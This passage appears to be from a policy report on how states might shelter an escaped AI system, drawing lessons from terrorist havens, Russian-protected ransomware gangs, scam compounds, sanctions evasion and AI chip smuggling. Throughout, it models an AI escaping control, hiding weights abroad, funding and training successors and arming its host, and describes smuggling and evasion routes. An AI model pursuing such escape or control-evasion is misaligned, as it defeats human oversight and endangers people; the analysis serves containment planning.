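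An escaped AI would fit these rules badly. Resolution 1373 would clearly apply if the AI were helping people commit terrorist acts, but probably not if it were only earning money and renting chips. Running on a foreign server also isn't an armed attack. States would probably need a new agreement requiring them to shut down escaped AIs, which would be much easier to negotiate before any state was profiting from one.

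### What carries over to an AI

Pressure did work on Sudan and Libya, but slowly. Sudan held out for three years after the American designation, and Libya for seven years after the first UN sanctions. By the earlier estimate, a host with 10,000 chips could train a new trillion-parameter model in almost a year. If it held out as long as Sudan, it could train about three, and each might make the next round of sanctions less effective. Al-Qaeda also grew while diplomats argued, but it had to recruit and train people one at a time.

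Expelling an AI would achieve even less than expelling bin Laden did. He left his businesses behind and needed a plane and a place that would take him. An AI would leave its chips behind too, but its weights could reach another country over the internet in minutes, or an official could carry them there on a disk. A coalition would therefore have to demand that the host delete the weights, and it would have trouble proving that the host had complied, because a disk is much easier to hide than a person.

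The more worrying difference is that an escaped AI might protect its host better than a terrorist group could. Bin Laden built a road and trained fighters, but neither could protect the Taliban from the United States. A capable AI might give its host cyberweapons or better air defences while the negotiations continued, so the host might not need a patron like Pakistan.

The coalition would have an advantage that the states pursuing bin Laden lacked. He had sympathisers among the people whose governments tolerated him, and Omar apparently believed in him. An escaped AI would start without a popular cause or a religious bond with its host. Most governments would shelter it for what it could deliver, and some might secretly betray it if other states offered more, though they would have to hide the plan from an AI that might be reading their messages.

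## How do states protect cybercriminals at low cost to themselves?

Ransomware gangs are the closest existing parallel to an escaped AI that operates worldwide under a state's protection. They break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its files, and demand money to undo the damage. Many of the most successful gangs operate from Russia. The arrangement has lasted because it requires little of the Russian government beyond leaving the gangs alone. The government doesn't have to arm them or give them land for training camps.

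### Russia's bargain with its hackers

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so a Russian hacker is safe from foreign courts as long as he stays at home. Under an unwritten understanding, Russian police usually ignore him if he spares Russian targets. Some gangs build this rule into their software, which checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, British officials have said these criminals benefit from the Russian state's "tacit consent".

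Recorded Future, which owns The Record, has tracked the relationship between the Russian state and cybercriminals since *Dark Covenant* (2021). The company sells information about cyber threats, so it benefits when they look serious, but its reports are the most detailed. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes arrangements ranging from direct links with the security services to silent toleration. It also finds that ransomware gangs, which already spared Russia and other former Soviet states, have since May 2024 banned attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The gangs apparently adjust their targets to suit Russian foreign policy.

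Some cybercriminals also work for the state occasionally. In leaked chats, a senior member of the Conti gang nicknamed Professor gave Russian military intelligence a list to review, and mentioned contacts in the foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. Conti reportedly targeted members of the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In July 2020, Conti broke into an American military contractor, whose files seem to have reached the Russian government. Recorded Future can't tell whether anyone ordered that attack. Most of the evidence comes from conversations between criminals, who have good reason to exaggerate their connections.

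The host benefits from this arrangement because the gangs bring in foreign money, probably pay bribes and sometimes deliver secrets, while other countries suffer most of the damage. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that American organisations made up 49.3 percent of the victims that the security company Black Kite counted in the year to March 2026. Russia can also deny responsibility more easily than North Korea, whose state hackers stole an estimated $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025).

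### Evil Corp

The best-documented case of closer protection is that of Evil Corp. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that the gang is accused of using malware to extort millions of dollars from hundreds of financial institutions in more than 40 countries. In 2019 the United States indicted its alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, imposed sanctions on the gang and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. According to the sanctions notice, Yakubets was working for Russia's FSB as of 2017.

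HSToday's *Russia’s FSB Protected Evil Corp Gang That Carried Out Nato Cyber-Attacks* summarises a fuller account that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) published in October 2024. Russian intelligence services had asked the gang to attack NATO countries. After the American measures of 2019, the gang protected its members through family links to the FSB, chiefly Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former FSB officer. Yakubets was still free five years after the reward was announced.

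The NCA has no product to sell, but it works for a government hostile to Russia. The teiss article *UK sanctions cyber crime gang it says Russia charged with attacking NATO* points out that the agency also gave no further details of the alleged attacks on NATO members. The family connection is easier to check than the spying. If the NCA is right about both, a government can go from tolerating a gang to something like actively sponsoring it without any public decision.

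The sanctions did make Evil Corp's business harder. American victims could no longer lawfully pay it, so its members disguised their ransomware under new names and later used another gang's.

### REvil and the phone call

The Russian government can withdraw its protection, and in January 2022 it seemed to be doing so. Pressure on it had started in May 2021, when a gang called DarkSide forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down. The Conversation's *How the Biden administration is making gains in an uphill battle* reports that the shutdown stopped the flow of nearly half the petrol and jet fuel to the American East Coast. A month later another gang, REvil, attacked the meat producer JBS. In July it attacked more than 1,000 businesses around the world through the software company Kaseya. President Biden telephoned President Putin and urged him to act.

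For months Russia took no visible action against REvil. According to Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, the FBI wanted Yevgeniy Polyanin for alleged attacks with REvil's software, and reporters traced him to a $380,000 house in Siberia, where he apparently lived undisturbed. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian accused of writing the software, went to Poland, where police arrested him in October 2021 at America's request. An American court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

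On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced raids across Russia against the REvil gang, in which police detained 14 suspects and seized 426 million rubles and nearly two dozen expensive cars. The FSB said REvil had "ceased to exist", though the gang had already shut down in 2021. American officials believed one of the detained men had carried out the Colonial Pipeline attack, but they didn't expect Russia to hand him over. One official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that they expected Russia to prosecute the men itself.

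Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation collapsed. In April a senior Russian security official, Oleg Khramov, said Washington had closed the channel for discussing cybersecurity, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. An American spokesperson said the two countries' working group had not met since the war began. Tufts University's *Mutual Warning* reports that Khramov also complained that the Americans had shared too little evidence and mainly wanted to show their public that they had made Russia act.

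The case against REvil shrank as a result. According to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports*, prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of making purchases with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. They had no testimony from the victims and little hope of finding them.

Only eight of the 14 men went to trial. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years, as Greig reported in *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five years for card fraud in June 2025 but were released immediately because they had already spent so long in custody. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) says their case was unrelated to REvil's famous ransomware attacks. *Dark Covenant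 3.0* instead reports arrests in 2023 and suspended sentences, but The Record's court reports are more specific and probably right.

Eight hackers spent years in custody, probably because of American diplomatic pressure. But the timing made many people suspicious. SC Media reports that some observers thought Russia was doing the minimum to avoid sanctions, while others thought it wanted to give America a reason to stay out of Ukraine. In either case, Russia would have been using the prisoners as bargaining chips, and they were much less useful once the invasion started. The United States then imposed severe sanctions over Ukraine, which left it with less to threaten Russia with over ransomware.

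### Working around the host

Other governments could still attack whatever the gangs kept outside Russia. American agents disrupted the ALPHV gang, also known as BlackCat, in December 2023, and American and British agencies disrupted LockBit two months later. In May 2024 Europol and its partners launched Operation Endgame against ransomware gangs' suppliers, including the makers of programs used to gain initial access to a victim's network. Police seized servers, put suspects on the EU's most-wanted list and published videos aimed at individual hackers.

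The gangs also need servers. Firms known as "bulletproof" hosts rent them to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and police. In 2025 Western governments sanctioned several of these firms, including Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Sanctions can't switch off a server in Russia, but they can make it harder for its owner to buy equipment, rent network capacity or receive money from abroad. Such firms would be well suited to hosting an escaped AI that had an income.

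The third target was money laundering. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized equipment and cryptocurrency from three services run by a Russian, Sergei Ivanov. The best known was Cryptex. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had arrested nearly 100 people connected with these services and seized $16 million in rubles.

Recorded Future doubts that anybody could have prepared raids on this scale in a week. It infers that Russian authorities had watched Ivanov for some time and acted when protecting him became embarrassing, but left Conti's leaders mostly alone because they supplied intelligence. That is plausible, but money launderers can be useful to spies too. British police say Russian intelligence used another laundering network to help fund a spy ring in Britain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cash-for-Crypto Laundromat Used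 to Fund Marsalek’s UK Spy Ring* (2025). Rivalry between agencies may explain the difference in treatment just as well, since some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or friendly and that the police were on America's side.

Ransoms are hard to freeze because victims usually pay them in bitcoin. The companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, can freeze a suspect's coins, but no company controls bitcoin. Bitcoin made up 97 percent of the transactions in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a report by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious payments from financial institutions. Police can follow bitcoin on its public ledger, but to recover it they usually need the owner's password or the help of an exchange.

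### Did the disruption work?

Two sets of figures show how much the gangs have earned. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up payments to accounts it has linked to ransomware. FinCEN's totals come from the reports it receives and include some attempted payments.

| Year | Chainalysis estimate | Reported to FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | about $620 million |
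| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million so far, perhaps $900 million in the end | – |

*FinCEN's 2022 figure follows from its statement that payments rose 77 percent in 2023. The 2021 and 2022 estimates from Chainalysis are early ones, which it tends to raise later.*

In 2024 payments fell by 29 percent on one measure and 33 percent on the other. FinCEN links the fall to the action against ALPHV and LockBit. That is reasonable, because the two gangs had received more than a quarter of all payments in FinCEN's three years of data. But payments had also fallen by 42 percent in 2022, before either takedown, and then more than doubled. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* covers that earlier swing. When payments change this much from year to year, a single year's fall after a police operation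 is weak evidence that the operation caused it.

The fall in 2024 also came fairly late in the year. By the first estimate, in The Hacker News' *Ransomware Extortion* (2025), victims paid $459.8 million in the first half, which leaves about $354 million for the second. Police disrupted LockBit in February, but its hackers may have kept collecting for a few months from victims who were already negotiating, or something else may have caused the fall.

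Victims' decisions probably account for much of the change. Only 28 percent paid in 2025, a record low, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Companies have become better at recovering from attacks, and regulators discourage payment. Many victims have also learned that gangs often break their promises to delete stolen data. Governments deserve some credit for the lower payment rate, but it doesn't depend on their reaching anyone in Russia.

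The apparent 8 percent fall in 2025 may not be real, because the 2025 count is incomplete and Chainalysis has already revised the 2024 count upwards. At the same stage a year earlier, the 2024 count was $813 million, so revenue was roughly flat. A rival tracing company, TRM Labs, also found little change and put the 2025 total at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

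Meanwhile, the gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025, although they sometimes invent victims or list old ones again. If revenue was flat, each claimed attack earned about a third less. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* concludes that disruption has raised the gangs' costs without drastically reducing their attacks. The first half of 2026 is consistent with this. Black Kite counted 146 active groups by June, and LeMagIT's *Ransomware : léger recul en juin pour conclure un semestre intense* (2026) recorded 705 attacks that month, over 25 percent more than in June 2025.

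### Scam compounds and local protectors

In Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, criminals buy protection from militias and politically connected businessmen and run compounds where workers defraud strangers online with fake romances and investments. Traffickers lured many of the workers there with false job offers, and guards stop them from leaving.

KK Park, one of the best-known scam compounds, lies in a part of Myanmar controlled by an ethnic Karen militia. The United States sanctioned the militia and its leader, Saw Chit Thu, in May 2025, accusing them of leasing land to the scammers and providing security. The militia was allied with Myanmar's army, which had left it to run the area. An escaped AI could make a similar deal with a local commander without involving the government.

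The compounds depended on neighbouring Thailand for electricity, fuel and internet connections. In February 2025 Thailand stopped supplying these to several places on the Myanmar side of the border, and local militias released about 7,000 people. Many compounds kept operating with diesel generators and Starlink satellite terminals. Myanmar's army raided KK Park that October, and SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected compounds. Some of the scammers moved elsewhere.

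A data centre would be harder to keep running through a power cut. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would draw 15 MW. Diesel generators using a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour would burn 90,000 litres a day to power it, or about three tanker lorry loads. A militia could perhaps arrange these deliveries for a while, but it would have trouble hiding them.

In Cambodia the protection seems to have come from higher up. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman, Chen Zhi, had advised two prime ministers. American prosecutors charged Chen with running forced-labour scam compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. His company denied the allegations. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China, which had also been investigating him. His connections had apparently protected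 him for years, until he became a problem for Cambodia's relations with both America and China. Few hosts would keep protecting an escaped AI for long if both countries wanted it shut down, though a host's patrons would first need to agree on that.

### What the treaties require

The main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Russia never joined and has objected to a provision that lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other country's government. Russia proposed a United Nations treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state joins.

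A government that belongs to either treaty can still protect a hacker. If it refuses to extradite him because he is its citizen, it must refer the case to its prosecutors, but neither treaty ensures that they pursue it seriously. The government could appear to comply by trying him over just two stolen cards. It may also refuse to help an investigation if, in its own judgement, helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Neither treaty has inspectors who could enter a country and search a data centre.

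Russia and the United States have a treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, signed in 1999, but it didn't prevent their cooperation from ending in 2022. Khramov said in December 2025 that they could resume work under the treaty if Washington wanted to, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). The treaty gives police forces a procedure for working together, but it can't make an unwilling government use it.

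These agreements would also be harder to apply to an escaped AI, because they provide for arresting and extraditing people. The UN convention covers seizing computer data too, so a cooperative host state might use it to hand over a copy of the weights. But the convention doesn't clearly oblige a state to stop running a model that has committed no crime there.

### If the AI behaved like a ransomware gang

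An escaped AI could probably get this kind of protection more easily than the bargain Shulman describes. It would leave the host's own companies alone, rent computers from a local firm and perhaps occasionally pass something useful to the security services. No leader would have to sign an agreement or trust it with a robot factory. If another government complained, the host could ask for proof that the AI was there, and tracing it to that country might take months.

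A state that sheltered an escaped AI the way Russia shelters ransomware gangs might come to regret it. The FSB can arrest the members of a gang that grows too powerful, as it showed in January 2022, but an AI with copies abroad could survive a raid on its data centre. Recorded Future describes Russian officials as managing hackers as a market, with occasional arrests to remind them who is in charge. Officials used to that system might assume they could manage an AI the same way.

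Outside disruption would also work less well against an escaped AI. Much of the damage police did to the gangs came from making criminals trust one another less. Since Operation Endgame, gangs have become choosier about whom they recruit, and some demand deposits of about $5,000 from newcomers. Small new gangs often write ransomware so poor that victims can unlock their files without paying. Copies of an AI might have much less reason to suspect one another, and a copy that survived a raid would be as skilled as the one police shut down.

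The world has been able to tolerate ransomware because its harm is limited and victims can usually recover. Cutting the gangs' income by a third is worth doing, even if they are still operating the next year. The same cut to an escaped AI's income would slow its growth, which might give other states time to agree on a stronger response. But if the AI were using the money to train a more dangerous successor, the cut would delay the successor without preventing it.

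## How do states under sanctions get what they are denied?

A coalition that couldn't reach an escaped AI might try to sanction the state sheltering it. Other countries could refuse to sell the host chips, buy its exports or handle its money. Governments have been getting round such restrictions for decades, so sanctions might deny the host much less than they appear to.

### Getting 10,000 chips past an embargo

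Suppose a haven under embargo wants the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, which would come in 1,250 servers. No server maker will knowingly sell to it, so it sets up a front company in a country that is allowed to buy them. The company says it is building a local data centre and declares itself the final user. When the servers arrive, the company re-exports them with papers that misstate the product or destination, perhaps through a second front company in a third country. Each extra company gives investigators another business register to search and another government to ask for help.

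In a similar case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with helping to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, an intermediary in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers, which went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and eventually to China. The smugglers allegedly hid this with repackaging, misleading documents and dummy servers, presumably to deceive inspectors. One of the accused, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

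A haven could bring in the chips by air, since an eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and the whole order would fit on two large cargo planes. Ships with hidden owners matter more for its fuel and exports. A tanker supplying North Korea can switch off the transponder that reports its position, meet a North Korean vessel at sea and pump oil across. The tanker may belong to a shell company with no other assets, and if a government blacklists the ship, the owner can rename it and register it under another flag. Running 10,000 chips on diesel, as in the earlier example, would take about 200,000 barrels a year. That is two-fifths of the refined oil the United Nations allows North Korea to import, although North Korea could burn its own coal instead.

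The buyer then has to pay, and most international dollar payments pass through a bank that must obey American law. A front company can still use dollars as long as its bank doesn't know who is behind it. Otherwise the haven can barter, pay in another currency or use cryptocurrency. North Korea already trades raw materials and weapons for cryptocurrency, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.

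All these middlemen charge for the risk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the haven might pay between $525 million and $700 million for hardware that would cost another buyer $350 million.

### Why third countries help

When sanctions lead American firms to leave a market, competition falls and prices rise, so firms elsewhere that ignore the sanctions can make unusual profits by moving in. The political scientist Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), blames these outsiders for most of the failures of American sanctions.

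In *Busted Sanctions*, Early distinguishes between helping a sanctioned state for profit and helping it for political reasons. Traders in the United Arab Emirates sent goods on to Iran because it paid well. The Soviet Union gave Cuba huge amounts of aid to defeat an American embargo, at great cost to itself. Early tested both kinds of help on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, and found that each separately made a substantial difference to whether the sanctions worked.

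In an earlier study of 77 cases, *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early found that close allies of the country imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to undermine them by trading with the target. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of lecture notes, quotes his explanation that allies cooperate when it costs them little, but rely on the alliance to protect them from punishment when the profits are high. He names Britain, Canada and Japan among the most likely to trade with the target. Ideological rivals of the United States are more likely to send aid.

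His data end before the United States began regularly threatening to cut foreign banks off from the dollar for dealing with its enemies, so allies may be more careful now. The finding still suggests that a coalition should watch its own members' traders at least as closely as it watches Russia. An escaped AI could also make sanctions busting more profitable than ever, because a haven could offer its suppliers software, drug designs or stolen trade secrets. Cuba, by comparison, could offer the Soviet Union sugar and a location near Florida.

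### How often sanctions succeed

The usual estimate is that sanctions work about a third of the time. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, counted 34 percent of 204 cases as at least partly successful. It scored each case on how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, both from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when their aims were modest, such as freeing a prisoner, and about three times in ten when they sought a major change of policy.

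Robert Pape thought this far too generous. In 1997 he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Elliott replied that Pape was demanding that sanctions work alone, when governments nearly always combine them with other pressure.

The count may also be too low. Daniel Drezner points out that a government that expects sanctions to hurt will often give way when threatened, and lists of imposed sanctions leave those cases out. A threat might therefore be enough to stop a trading country from taking in an escaped AI. By the time sanctions began, the coalition would face a host that had expected them and gone ahead.

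Surrendering the AI would be a major concession, so the lower success rate is the better guide. Pape's objection also matters more here than it would in a dispute over a prisoner. Iran is probably the most encouraging recent case. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports. But the agreement let Iran keep part of the programme, and a coalition could hardly accept a similar compromise over an AI.

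### North Korea's money

Few countries have been under heavier sanctions than North Korea. Between 2006 and 2017 the UN Security Council passed ten resolutions against its nuclear and missile programmes. They ban arms sales and most of the country's main exports and limit its oil imports. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in the same years, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads.

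Theft has replaced much of the trade North Korea lost. Its hackers took $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and just over $2 billion in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit that February. In 2026 they took $6.36 billion from another exchange, Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) puts the Binance theft at 22 percent of the country's annual output. The FBI blames a group called TraderTraitor for both the Bybit and Binance thefts. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* think the group may have only a dozen or so members and believe it is using AI.

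TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts $7.4 billion stolen from January through October 2026, more than in the previous nine years combined. TRM has a commercial interest because it sells tools for tracing such thefts, but the FBI also attributes the largest one to North Korea. Stablecoin issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion of the money stolen from Binance, though TRM says the thieves still hold $2.4 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

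North Korea has earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, or roughly $5 billion a year. Its cryptocurrency thefts in 2026 come to about $4.7 billion, excluding funds that were frozen, so the Straits Times' claim that stolen cryptocurrency now dwarfs the Russian income looks exaggerated. Either source alone could cover smugglers' prices for 10,000 chips several times over.

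A state like North Korea could easily afford to run an escaped AI. It might even find the AI most useful for stealing money, since AI agents can increasingly do the kind of theft that earned billions for a dozen people. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics thinks the stolen money, together with support from Moscow and Beijing, gives Kim Jong-un less reason to compromise on nuclear weapons. An AI that brought in as much would weaken sanctions in the same way.

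### How Russia weakened sanctions it had voted for

Russia voted for all ten resolutions. It could not repeal them later, because they have no expiry date and ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea was easier to end than the sanctions it monitored, because its mandate had to be renewed every year. Its members, who included Russians and Chinese, investigated evasion and named ships, companies and banks in two reports a year. By March 2024 Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the arms embargo, and the Panel had been looking into the trade. That month Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate, and the Panel closed on 30 April. Every sanction remained in force, but the UN had nobody to investigate breaches.

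Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team has published useful work, including the theft figures for 2024, but it had issued only two reports by August 2026, about half as many as the UN Panel of Experts would have produced. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members think the team lacks the authority of a UN body. North Korea calls it "illegal", according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*.

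The team can share what its members' intelligence services know. It has more trouble persuading countries outside the group, which may see it as an American project. Smugglers use those countries' ports and banks. A future agreement on escaped AIs could avoid part of this problem by letting inspections continue until members voted to end them, so that any member could use its veto to keep them going.

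### How many chips get through

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smuggling seemed minor at first. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China that year.

CNAS was far more worried by June 2025, when *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* argued that smuggling had probably grown large enough to significantly undermine the controls. The report's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is so wide because the estimate relies on guesses about how many vendors there are, based on the few that journalists have found, and how much each one sells.

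Epoch AI built on this method and added a second one. It totaled the alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations, lost shipments and undetected cases, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute. The methods are not fully independent, because some cases appear in both. Still, the documented allegations alone would make smuggling a large business.

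| Chips | H100-equivalents | Clusters of 10,000 chips | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged Super Micro diversion | 141,000 | 14 | 10% |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 29 | 20% |
| Same, median | 660,000 | 66 | 45% |
| Same, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 160 | 108% |
| American licences for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | about 879,000 | 88 | 60% |

*Shares are of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI site, in November 2026. The last row counts each licensed chip as one H100-equivalent, which is slightly low for the AMD chips among them.*

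A haven could get a useful cluster from one good smuggling network. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers from the alleged Super Micro scheme reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in that case, this is about 16,000 chips. A frontier cluster would be much harder to get. The median estimate for all known and unknown smuggling into China over two years is less than half of one Colossus 2, and those chips went to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time. They are also of several types, which makes them harder to combine for training.

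China is also an unusually good place to smuggle chips to. Reselling controlled chips is legal there, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising them in 2024. A small, isolated haven would have no such market. It might have to buy from Chinese dealers, and its supply would then depend on whether China allowed the sales.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Prosecutors have become much busier. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In October, authorities arrested a California businessman accused of helping send more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

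Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how slow enforcement can be. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US Commerce Department started investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The investigation was still going on in November 2026, and nobody had charged the company, which denies wrongdoing.

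American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In April 2025 the government restricted even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it relented in July. That December, President Trump allowed sales of the much better H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records on 19 November 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that they cover 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese companies in six months, out of 3.4 million requested. An official had told the committee in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. But if all the approved chips had shipped, China would have received more compute legally in half a year than smugglers had probably brought it in two years.

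Congress now wants to reduce that freedom. By early December, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century, but none of the three was yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres, which a Commerce Department rule began to restrict in November. The Match Act would limit allied countries' sales of chipmaking machines.

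The Chip Security Act is the most relevant to a haven, because it would require exported chips to have some form of location tracking or inventory check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, identifies two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. Regular audits could satisfy the requirement, and they would not have to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal background and the final text may differ, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case makes the first criticism more credible.

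### Are advanced chips an exception?

Sanctions made North Korea poorer and its weapons more expensive, but did not stop it from building them. AI chips might be easier to withhold than the goods earlier embargoes covered. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to uranium. States that controlled uranium could limit who built nuclear weapons, and nearly all governments share an interest in keeping chips away from terrorists and small pariah states.

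Few companies make advanced AI chips. CNAS (2026) describes TSMC's manufacturing capacity as the main limit on how fast AI companies can expand. Because the industry has more orders than it can fill, it could turn away doubtful customers without losing sales. Smugglers of oil or rifles have many more producers to buy from.

The comparison with uranium fails once a state has the goods, however. Natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, which takes years in large plants that inspectors can watch. A chip works as soon as its owner plugs it in. It needs electricity, cooling and an occasional spare part, which a haven can take from a broken server. The machines that make chips need regular servicing by their manufacturers, chiefly ASML, which gives a coalition real power over a country that wants to produce its own chips. An early version of the Match Act would have banned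 servicing of restricted machines in China, but the current one only requires American permission. Either rule would have little effect on a haven that smuggled in finished chips.

An embargo would be most effective at stopping a haven from keeping up with AI development elsewhere. If the largest AI site kept doubling every seven months, a haven with a fixed number of chips would fall behind it by a further factor of about 11 in two years. Even a leaky embargo that tripled the time a haven needed to expand would be valuable if the danger was that its AI would overtake everyone else's. It would help much less against an AI that could already cause a disaster with the chips it had.

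A country such as Malaysia, where large data centres are already running, would have its chips before it took in the AI and before anyone considered sanctions. The Chip Security Act, as the House committee passed it, applies to chips that are exported or change hands within a foreign country. It would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they moved.

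## When can one defecting state defeat everyone else's effort?

Even a leaky embargo would keep most of the world's chips away from a haven. Whether that is enough depends on the coalition's goal, because some collective tasks fail as soon as one member drops out, while others are barely affected.

### Three kinds of collective task

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air or the end of a disease. Economists used to assume that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the result for everybody, and sometimes the largest does. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n states and X is what they all end up with, the three rules are:

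- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- Best effort: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Pollution cuts add up, so the result depends on total effort. A sea wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the world, however little the others do. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global problems between states in the same way, by whether the outcome depends on the total effort, the weakest effort or the best one.

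Containing an escaped AI involves weakest-link, total-effort and best-effort tasks. Erasing every copy is an extreme weakest-link task, because a copy on a private disk would survive even if every government complied. Denying the AI most of the world's compute is a total-effort task. If a state with 1 percent of the chips gives the AI all of them, the other 99 percent are still out of the AI's reach. Building a defence is a best-effort task, because a country that finds a way to detect the AI, or fixes the software flaws it exploits, can share the result with everyone.

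A small defector can therefore ruin the first of these tasks but not the other two. A coalition's actual task probably lies in between. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's rules as extreme cases and studies "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones can partly make up for them. A haven running one copy on a few thousand chips would fit that description, because it would reduce the value of everyone else's work without eliminating it.

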